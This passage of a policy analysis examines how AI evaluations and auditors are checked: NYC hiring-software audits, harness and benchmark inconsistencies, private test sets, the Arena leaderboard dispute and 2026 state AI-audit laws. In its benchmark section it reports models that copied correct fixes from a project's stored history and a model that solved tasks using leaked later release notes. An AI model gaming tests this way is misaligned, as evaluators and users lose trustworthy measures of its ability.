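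Auditors can also corrupt the inspections of their work. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, some of them from a former PCAOB employee whom the firm had hired, and improved the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The colleges that checked auditors' work in Gujarat arrived unannounced, but surprise inspections are harder to arrange when inspectors and auditors come from the same small profession. AI testing has a similarly small pool of experts, who often move between companies and government institutes.

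The PCAOB's experience suggests that confidentiality need not prevent inspection, because its inspectors have a legal right to see confidential client records and a duty to protect them. In China, where they could not exercise that right, the board could do little for years. Chinese authorities granted full access in 2022, after Congress had threatened to ban the shares of companies whose auditors could not be inspected from American exchanges. The proposed "auditor of auditors" for AI would need a similar power to see models and test records. It would also need standards to inspect against, and AI evaluators have few agreed rules on what evidence to collect, whereas financial auditors have detailed ones.

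Funding is another obstacle. The PCAOB's 2025 budget of about $400 million came from fees on thousands of listed companies and brokers. A few AI developers could easily afford to fund a smaller body, but each would pay a large share of that body's budget and might expect some influence in return.

### Audits of hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to software that screens or ranks job applicants. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that employers must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on their websites. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the software selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected most often to get an impact ratio. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's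 impact ratio is 0.7. American officials conventionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early attempt to find out what audits employers had published. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for them as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates.

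| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a job open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| No job open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that the law did not cover its software. The law covers a score only if it outweighs every other factor or plays a similarly decisive part, and employers judge this for themselves. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up inquiry, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law.

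The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study by Lara Groves and colleagues, some people in the audit industry said they believed that many or even most tools on the market fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had posted a report with low ratios for two groups, then removed it before the students began their search.

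Employers had a good reason to hide bad results. The city's fines could total at most about $547,500 a year, while a published report of discrimination could help applicants or the federal government bring a much more expensive lawsuit. The auditors may have been honest, but the public would still be misled if clients published only the reports they liked. Randomly assigning auditors would not solve this problem. In the Gujarat trial, about 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not clearly change that share.

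The study cannot show what share of employers broke the law or whether discrimination fell. It took place a few months after the law took effect, and companies that recruit Cornell graduates may not be typical. The students also could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

Later evidence suggests that some of the silence was non-compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's own enforcement agency had found one. The sample was small, but the gap shows that a closer review could find problems the responsible agency had missed.

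According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law also leaves open how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Most employers rent the software from a vendor, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine its inner workings or training data. Outside evaluators who can send questions to an AI model but cannot inspect it are in a similar position. The market for these audits is already concentrated. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* cites a 2025 study in which three firms had produced more than half of the published reports.

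Uncertainty about who must comply should be less of a problem with the largest AI developers, because there are so few that a regulator could list them by name and treat a missing report as a breach. Selective publication is a more serious risk, because outsiders have little chance of discovering what an unpublished audit found when the product is secret. *Null Compliance* recommends that employers send their reports to a common repository in a consistent format. This would make published audits easier to find, but a company could still withhold an unfavourable audit unless auditors had to register each one before starting it.

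## Measurements of AI evaluation software, benchmarks and leaderboards

AI evaluators have already abandoned several harnesses, benchmarks and leaderboards, which gives some idea of how hard it is to switch. Large collections of published scores also show which habits evaluators kept when they changed tools.

### One model with two scores

In 2023, Meta's model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 in one evaluation and 48.8 in another on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores and attributes the gap to the harnesses, the software used to run the benchmark. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran the leaderboard that showed the lower score and explained the gap in a blog post in June 2023. The questions were the same, but the harnesses laid out the prompt differently and used different methods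 to identify the model's answer.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Suppose that the right answer to a question is B, and that a model gives "The" a probability of 40%, "B" 25% and "A" 15%. With these invented numbers, the three methods then in use could mark the same model differently:

| Harness | What it compared | Mark in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The original MMLU code | The four letters A to D | Right, because B is the likeliest letter |
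| Stanford's HELM | Every possible next word | Wrong, because "The" is likelier than "B" |
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | The full text of the four answers | Right or wrong, depending on how likely the model finds each wording |

The choice also affected rankings. Falcon 40B beat LLaMA 65B by 52.7 to 48.8 under EleutherAI's method but lost by 57.1 to 63.7 under HELM's. EleutherAI changed its harness to follow the original method soon after the discrepancy became public.

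Prompt wording now matters less on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular sets of testing code for GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult science questions. The four use different instructions and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. One model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% when Epoch varied the prompt and temperature. A score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points, so chance could explain that range. Developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond also match those from independent runs.

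The tools that a harness gives a model matter far more. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. A fixed adjustment can't correct for this, because the effect depends on the model. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds on a benchmark that asks models to reproduce published research. One scaffold was cheaper with both versions of Claude Opus that they examined, but it raised one version's accuracy and lowered the other's.

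Limits on time and output length can make a model fail questions it could otherwise answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to do GPQA-Diamond properly, and some hosts allow fewer. In Epoch's tests, other hosts returned empty or shortened answers, or took longer than the ten minutes allowed. Epoch counted these errors as wrong answers to compare hosts, but it does not count them that way in its published scores. The way a harness connects to a model can also affect scores. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer service agents, between its own programming interface and the common one based on OpenAI's.

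Some differences between evaluation runs can be found only by comparing individual answers, not average scores. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results with Stanford's official records. In one benchmark, the two runs used different examples because a data-processing tool changed the order of the rows. In another, a model's official score was zero because its answers came back empty, whereas in the new run it produced answers and received a low score.

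Two evaluation programs can also use the same name for different calculations. Researchers who compress models often report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The formula is e^(L/N), where L is the total prediction error. N is the number of tokens in some programs and the number of words in others.

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
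| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

OPT's perplexity is about twice Llama's when calculated per token but only 40% higher when calculated per word. Both calculations are correct, but comparing one model's per-token figure with the other's per-word figure would be meaningless.

### Who owns the harnesses

| Harness | Owner or main maintainer | Code | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI, a non-profit research group | Open | Researchers who train or compare open models |
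| HELM | Stanford University | Open | Stanford's own leaderboards and other academics |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Open | Government institutes and independent evaluators |
| Promptfoo | A company that OpenAI agreed to buy in 2026 | Open, with paid products | Companies that test their own AI applications |
| Internal frameworks, such as DeepSeek's | The model developer | Usually closed | The developer |

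None of the three harnesses that researchers use most belongs to a large AI developer. Inspect has become the common choice for safety testing. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, the institute published Inspect in May 2024, and the tool has since attracted more than 240 contributors. UK AISI also launched a companion collection of over 200 ready-made tests, Inspect Evals, partly because evaluators lacked shared standards of measurement. Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, a funding page, lists UK AISI, America's CAISI and METR among the users. The British and American governments therefore use the same code, and a bug in it could affect both.

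A non-profit in London now maintains the collection. The code is as open as before, but Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* explains that the project now accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance. Others can report problems, with logs that demonstrate them, or list tests they host themselves.

Commercial testing tools are more exposed to a change of owner. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents in businesses, and promised to keep developing the open-source version. Webster and D'Angelo report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used the tool and 130,000 use it each month. Some of them use it to choose between OpenAI's models and those of its competitors, so if the sale closes,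 OpenAI will own a tool used to compare its own models with rival ones.

In a similar case in 2025, Anthropic hired the team behind Humanloop, a London company that sold evaluation tools, and Humanloop closed its service. Meta also bought 49% of Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, that year. If OpenAI neglects Promptfoo, its open licence lets users continue an independent copy, provided somebody maintains it. Humanloop's users had no such option because its service was not openly licensed.

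### What it costs to change harness

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, built its own harness and then gave it up in late 2024. It gives its reasons in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*.

| For moving to Inspect | Against |
|---|---|
| No need to build the same features that others are building | Less control over the design |
| Easier to share tests, which had been painful to convert for partners | A general tool is more complex than one built for Apollo's needs |
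| Easier to share expertise with other teams | Longer waits for new features |
| Support for open tools that everyone can use | Possibly weeks of work to convert existing tests, and new bugs |

Apollo tried Inspect for three months before deciding to switch. The UK team's speed persuaded it, since some of the features it requested arrived the next morning. Apollo also expected Inspect to gain features that it would have needed months to build itself. Switching therefore took a modest amount of work, less than Apollo expected to save.

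METR's *Vivaria* says that METR is making a similar move, from its own web-based tool, Vivaria, to Inspect, and recommends Inspect for new projects. It doesn't give reasons. Existing users can keep Vivaria, and a software bridge lets Inspect run tasks in METR's old format, like the converters in the economic models. METR has since built Hawk, a platform that runs Inspect tests on many cloud computers at once, as METR's *Hawk* describes.

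OpenAI's customers had less choice. Its testing service, Evals, stored customers' tests and results on the company's website. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the service's closure on 3 June 2026, made existing tests read-only on 31 October and scheduled the shutdown for 30 November, 180 days after the announcement. A guide from OpenAI (2026) explains how to rebuild the tests by hand in Promptfoo. It warns that some scores may differ and that customers should check any grader that uses an AI model before relying on it. Customers therefore had to do the work of moving even if they were happy with the old tool, and they may not be able to compare old results with new ones.

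These cases suggest that harnesses are not yet locked in. Skilled teams have left tools they built themselves, which are usually the hardest to give up. But Apollo and METR both moved towards the most popular option, and Arthur's model predicts such moves on the way to lock-in. Apollo chose Inspect partly because it expected others to choose it. A large organisation trying to leave Inspect would be a better test, but no such case is known. A government institute also pays for much of the work on Inspect, and its priorities could change.

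### A common format for results

Every Eval Ever is an attempt to agree on how to record a score, whichever harness produced it. Each test run gets one record, which holds these groups of information:

- Source: who ran the test, and whether they also developed the model.
- Model: its name, and the service or software that ran it.
- Settings: temperature, length limits and similar choices.
- Results: each score, its possible range, and whether a high number is good or bad.
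- Individual answers: an optional second file with the questions, the model's answers and the marks.

Its database keeps both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores as valid records, each labeled with the harness that produced it. Once the project has accepted a record, contributors can change or withdraw it only through a visible correction or retraction.

Converters do most of the work. The project has them for lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect, and volunteers have added others for particular leaderboards. The one for Inspect works roughly like this:

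1. It reads Inspect's log and takes out the time, the software version, the settings and the scores.
2. It puts the model's name into a standard form. If the log identifies the exact version, `openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini` becomes `openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`.
3. It attaches each standard error to its score, so that nobody mistakes it for a separate result.
4. It writes the record and, if the log contains individual answers, the second file.

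A separate program then checks that the required fields are there and have the right form. It cannot tell whether a score is true.

By 4 May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results in 31 original formats. Most results came from research papers. For 98% of the results, nobody had recorded which service ran the model. With each format weighted equally, an average of only 23% of results included the temperature setting.

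Batzner and colleagues chose to accept incomplete records because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results. This is sensible for a new format that needs users, but contributors don't have to report more than before, and the format could make incomplete reporting look acceptable. Missing fields are visible in the record, however, which makes it easier for a journal or regulator to require that information later.

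Current reporting habits also affect which fields exist. A setting got its own field only if at least one existing harness or published result already reported it, and most contributors thought it necessary and expected others to be able to supply it. An important setting that nobody records today therefore has no field. Later versions can add fields without changing old records, and a free-form section can hold extra details, but software may overlook those details, as it can overlook custom tags in XBRL.

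The process was fairly open. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback and about 110 more commented informally, but a small group of core maintainers makes the final decision in disputes.

A common format doesn't guarantee consistent names. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears twice among the 25 most-tested models in the database, under spellings that differ only in their hyphens, so the total of 22,235 models is too high. Evaluation Cards, which builds on the same data, merges such duplicates. It also replaces a claim like "GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH" with a path to the exact version, topic and scoring rule. Reuel and colleagues find that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation their scheme specifies.

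AI evaluation has 31 formats in use, so it clearly isn't locked into one. Its problem is closer to fragmentation, which converters make easier to solve because people can keep using the harness they prefer. The omission of settings has been much more persistent, since it occurs in nearly every format and converters can't fix it.

### Benchmarks concentrate, then wear out

In 2021 Bernard Koch and colleagues studied which benchmark datasets AI researchers had used between 2015 and 2020, before chatbots became popular. They found that most research communities were relying on fewer and fewer datasets, though language research was a partial exception. Datasets created by twelve institutions, including Stanford, Microsoft and Google, accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

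The Every Eval Ever database looks less concentrated, with the 25 most common benchmarks accounting for about a quarter of results. It can't show a trend since 2020, because it mixes results from different years and depends on what volunteers could collect. It does suggest how a single organisation can make a benchmark common. Six of the seven benchmarks with the most results are the six that Hugging Face picked for the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard, and they make up about 12% of the database. Their results remain in the database even though Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in 2025.

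The models are more concentrated than the tests. Apart from human baselines, five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems. Faults that affect only less popular models may therefore get little attention.

In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker estimates that most recent benchmarks last only months before models do too well on them, and that very good ones last a year or two. OpenAI's rejection of SWE-bench Verified and then of its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, fits this pattern. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI rejected it. Some models had copied the correct fix from a project's stored history instead of working it out.

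Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve. The change raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests. The switch was quick because one firm controlled the index, but anyone who had chosen a product by the old ranking might have chosen differently a week later.

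Some newer benchmarks depart from the SWE-bench method of marking answers only with a software project's own tests. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 tasks built with the help of more than 20 experienced open-source maintainers, at about 40 hours per task, or some 6,000 hours of expert work in total. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the tasks still come from real open-source issues, but maintainers also write a marking scheme that covers style and whether the change breaks anything else. Cognition says FrontierCode wrongly passes bad answers 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro.

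Changing the method is therefore possible but much more expensive than changing the benchmark, and it is unclear who will pay. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in what FrontierCode rewards, and Epoch rates the test as "Not enough info".

Individual benchmarks show few signs of lock-in, although replacing old scores can be expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the test runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even excluding the most expensive kinds of run. Most universities can't afford that, although a large developer easily can.

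### The case for hiding some questions

Public tests can leak into training data, as SWE-bench Verified did. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description never mentioned. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of another task and its solution when given only the task's ID.

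A fully secret test avoids this but creates other problems. Outsiders can't look for faulty questions, and careful outside reading helped expose the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro. Evaluators also have to send the questions to the model. According to Epoch AI, a developer's own service may offer weaker data protection than an independent host, so some evaluators avoid it for private tests. If the model is closed, they usually have to use the developer's service.

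Secrecy may also be incomplete. Epoch AI kept the problems in FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics benchmark, from the public, but OpenAI had paid for them and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. Epoch then prepared a set that OpenAI could not see. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and there is no evidence that it did, but outsiders could not check.

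Many designers now publish part of a test and hide the rest. Adamczewski, Owen and Rein released 22 of the 25 target programs in MirrorCode, a benchmark of long coding tasks, and kept three private. People can study the public part for errors. If a model scored much higher on the public part than on the private one, that would suggest it had seen the public part before. With only three hidden programs, though, chance could easily produce such a gap. NIST has long run tests on data that participants can't see.

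### What happened when a simulation hid the tests

Dave and colleagues used a simulation to study how private tests might affect a whole market. It has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, four kinds of funder, the media and 51 groups of customers, who interact over 40 monthly rounds. Depending on the run, either language models or simple rules made the plans for the developers, the regulator and the funders. Each developer has a level of ability in six areas, such as reasoning, coding and safety. A benchmark's score is a weighted average of these abilities plus some random noise, and customers' satisfaction is an average weighted differently to reflect what they need. The researchers measured the gap between score and satisfaction for each of 13 benchmarks.

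With language models as planners, the gap was smaller on ten of the thirteen benchmarks when all tests were private than when all were public. It was larger on the other three, which tested clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions. With simple rules instead, the gap was smaller on nine benchmarks and larger on four.

The explanation depends on how the simulation represents privacy. Its private tests weight the six abilities slightly differently from the public versions. In a hypothetical example, a developer's models score 80 for reasoning and 50 for knowledge.

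| Benchmark | Public version | Public score | Private version | Private score | Satisfaction | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 70% knowledge, 30% reasoning | 59 | 50% each | 65 | 55 | Widens from 4 to 10 |
| Logic | 70% reasoning, 30% knowledge | 71 | 50% each | 65 | 60 | Narrows from 11 to 5 |

The private medical test gives more weight to reasoning, which the models are already good at. Their scores on it therefore go up even though the models haven't become more useful to doctors.

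Dave and colleagues checked this by hiding the tests without changing their weights. Each benchmark's gap then widened in 40% to 70% of runs, with no stable pattern. In the simulation, secrecy alone therefore made little consistent difference, and the changed weights produced nearly all of the effect. The researchers based the size of the weight change partly on real evidence of inflated scores, but this single adjustment represents several things, including memorised answers and training aimed at the test, so it can't show how much each would matter in practice.

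A simulation like this can show that an outcome is possible and which assumptions it requires, but not how often it occurs, because the researchers chose the test weights and the customers' needs. When they measured the gap only for customers who care a lot about safety, it changed direction on four of the 13 benchmarks. Nobody has yet tested whether a real private benchmark has shifted its weights in this way. Evaluators could do so fairly easily by checking whether the public and private halves of a test rank the same models differently.

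### Arena and the power of a leaderboard

Arena is the best-known leaderboard for chatbots. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, reads two anonymous answers and votes for the better one. Only then does the site show which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the contests between them.

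Nobody can memorise the answers on Chatbot Arena because visitors keep asking new questions, but the operator decides which models appear, how often and under what rules. In April 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that these rules favoured large companies. They reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and that a developer could withhold the results of all but its best version. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena data, while 83 open models together had received less than a third. When they trained a model with a large share of this data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

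Arena replied that any developer could test private versions, and that it had published this policy a year earlier. It said that scores on the public leaderboard came from fresh votes for publicly available models. It also disputed some of the figures and pointed out that the training experiment used a fixed set of questions, not the live site. Several critics worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, though others came from universities and a non-profit institute.

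The dispute over private versions is partly about statistics. If a company tests 27 identical versions and each rating has a standard error of 6 points, the best will appear about 12 points better than it really is. That would raise its expected win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to 52%, and new votes would remove the error. If the versions really differ, however, the company can pick the one voters like best, and new votes won't remove that advantage. In an extreme case, a special chat version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place in April 2025, but the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower, and Arena then tightened its rules.

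By that time Arena was becoming a company. It raised $100 million in May 2025, began selling evaluations to AI developers that September, and reached a valuation of $1.7 billion in January 2026. It now earns money from some of the firms it ranks, a conflict of interest that credit rating agencies also face. Dave and colleagues ran a small simulation of paid submissions, but it is a poor guide to real outcomes. In one comparison, the effect on market concentration changed direction depending on whether language models or simple rules did the planning.

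Arena has stronger network effects than any benchmark or harness. Visitors come because it has the newest models, sometimes before their release, and developers submit models because the visitors are there. A rival would need to attract both groups at once. The public criticism in 2025 didn't noticeably reduce developers' interest in a high ranking. Lock-in would explain this, but so would most users thinking Arena's reply was good enough. Readers can consult several rankings for free and developers can submit to all of them, whereas Hossain and Morgan's players couldn't use several platforms at once. The field also carried on without Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had been popular too.

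## Contracts, laws and studies on AI auditors

Like Arena, some other evaluators earn money from the developers they assess. Much of the more detailed testing of advanced AI models happens under private contracts between a developer and an outside firm or non-profit. In 2026 several American states passed laws that will make some of this work a regulated trade. Most of these arrangements are still easy to change, but a few will become hard to undo once firms have built a business on them.

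### Who tests the models, and who pays

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation that developers cite in 75 system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators appear in several companies' cards, and a small set of donors, companies and governments funds them. Some of these evaluators get money from a developer they help to evaluate. Evaluators and funders do not disclose everything, so there may be more such links.

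| Kind of assessor | Examples | Usual source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | UK AISI, CAISI | Taxpayers |
| Non-profit evaluators | METR, SecureBio, Transluce | Donations and grants, and in some cases developers |
| Consulting firms | Accenture | The company under assessment |
| Startups | Vals AI; the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also sells insurance | Customers and investors |

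Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessors work from public information and publicly available products. A developer that grants more access usually does so through a one-off contract whose terms the public seldom sees, and the developer can influence when the evaluation happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) add in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers have withheld details of their models and set very short deadlines. Kalkar and Chowdhury have an interest in better terms because they work for Humane Intelligence, a company that could bid for such work, but other evaluators share their complaint.

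The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes its members' practice in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Members typically test first whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and, if it has, whether the safeguards are good enough. The Forum says outsiders can help at both stages, for example by confirming at the first that the company's tests measure the right abilities. But it recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", and the company decides when that is.

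Developers also advise evaluators on method. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many older evaluations treated models like chatbots. Such advice is useful because a developer knows a lot about how its models fail, but evaluators would be unwise to take all their methods from the company they are testing.

### Assurance levels and minimum conditions

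An audit can mean anything from reading a company's documents to searching its servers. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would tell readers how much an auditor was able to check. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge one system. Current audits reach this level at best, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all advanced AI. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and examines the whole organisation. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out a level 3 or 4 audit, for technical and organisational reasons.

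Such labels could help because outsiders can mistake a check of documented procedures for a check of security, as they did with DigiNotar's clean audit. But if a law or a customer requires only "an audit", a developer will probably buy the cheapest level, and the auditors that grow might be those who can do only level 1.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, which inspects American financial auditors. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Their other proposals include cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but do not settle on one. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and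 other groups that would carry out such audits, so they deserve credit for proposing a body that could bar their own employers from auditing.

In 2025, independent evaluators wrote a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues, the evaluator must be free to ask the model anything and, ideally, to examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough time, enough computing power to follow up surprising results, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the findings. Dave and colleagues report that the conditions also cover payments that depend on the result and when an evaluator should step aside because of a conflict of interest. Because AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, an evaluator could meet every condition this year and still lose its access next year.

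### What the 2026 laws require

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compulsory yearly audit of the largest developers | Official designation for evaluators that want it | Compulsory registration of AI auditors | Study of whether and how to license auditors |
| Key date | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registry and ban on unregistered auditors from 1 January 2029 | Possible bill in early 2027 |
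| Who may audit | A third party with demonstrated competence in model safety | An auditor that meets the state's criteria | Anyone who registers and pays the fee | Undecided |
| Who pays | The developer, but not according to the result | The assessed company may, but not according to the result | Left to the parties, under conflict-of-interest rules | Undecided |

### Illinois

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. These thresholds are in the statute, so only the legislature can change them, although a state agency will recommend updates every year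 from 2029.

Illinois's law on frontier AI requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a body of rules that accountants have developed since the 1940s. Nobody has written the equivalent for AI safety. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column in the accounting trade publication CPA Practice Advisor, points out that the law also leaves open who will do the audits.

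The vague phrase "generally accepted" is easy to revise because it ties nobody to a particular method. But auditors will need to decide what it means by 2028, and the first few reports may settle the question. Later auditors can defend themselves by pointing to what earlier ones did, and the phrase will then mean whatever a few firms chose in a hurry. California's criteria are not due until the day the Illinois audits start, so they may come too late to guide the first ones.

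The scope of the audit could also persist. Every large developer must write and publish a safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the company met the law's requirements for it. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must assess the company's internal controls. The law lists the topics that a framework must cover, such as how the company defines a catastrophic risk, but leaves much of the content to the developer. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass more easily than one with a stricter framework. If buyers and insurers start asking for a clean report, developers will have a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

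The payment rules forbid a fee that depends on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. However, the developer still chooses its auditor every year, so if it dislikes a report, it can hire a different auditor the next year. Illinois has none of the safeguards from the Gujarat trial: random assignment, central payment and repeat checks.

Illinois's publication rules make it much harder to hide a bad audit than it was under New York City's law on hiring software. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the copy to the state agency and the attorney general. The developer must also keep the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years, so investigators could later see what was redacted. The fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.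 Even $3 million is less than 0.6% of the yearly revenue of any company the audit rule covers.

If Congress passes an audit law, Illinois can let developers comply with that law instead of the state's, provided that the federal law is at least substantially equivalent and also requires independent audits. Companies would then not have to pay for two similar audits.

### California

SB 813 creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organization", for auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reprints the law. A state agency has until January 2028 to write the entry criteria and the procedure for suspending or removing an organisation. The agency must review these rules regularly and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Nobody has to hire a designated organisation. A California State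 Senate press release fairly describes the framework as voluntary and flexible.

Two clauses are less flexible than they look. The assessed company may pay its assessor "at reasonable market rates", as long as the amount does not depend on the outcome. The agency could later tighten its conflict-of-interest criteria, but firms that had grown by relying on developers' fees would oppose any rule that cut off that income. The agency must also align its criteria with existing audit standards as far as practicable. This saves work at first but may bring assumptions from accounting into AI safety, as happened with certificate authorities.

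California also rejected a proposal that would have been much harder to undo. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have let private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a later version in which the state would publish minimum standards. The final law has neither the presumption nor those standards. A court may consider an audit done to a standard identified under the law, but the audit does not decide the case.

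Dropping the presumption was probably wise, because a certificate that protected developers in court would have been worth buying even from a careless certifier. The same is true of a credit rating that regulations refer to.

The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may work as an auditor. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering, starting in 2029. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

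Licensed accountants who meet certain requirements are exempt from some of the registry's reporting and independence rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids regulating them twice, but it also makes entering the market cheaper for accounting firms than for a small group of security researchers. Any profession that gains a large share of a licensed market will defend the rule that helped it.

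The final text also has weaker rules than earlier drafts on auditors' employment with clients. Those drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version forbids seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, and generally bans relationships that would impair independence. The agency can issue further regulations, so it may be able to restore a fixed period.

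### Virginia and other governments

Virginia has committed to the least, since HB 797 only asks the legislature's technology commission to study independent verification organisations. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects the commission to recommend a licensing law and legislators to consider one in early 2027. Kalkar and colleagues describe the task more neutrally, as a study of whether such organisations would be feasible and useful. The Coalition is an advocacy group that offered wording for the Illinois bill and testified for the California bills, so it may be more confident about a licensing law than Virginia's legislators are.

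A study is easy to abandon, but it can still influence later decisions. If the commission hears mainly from organisations that hope for licences, it will learn more about entry requirements than about whether the state should test models itself.

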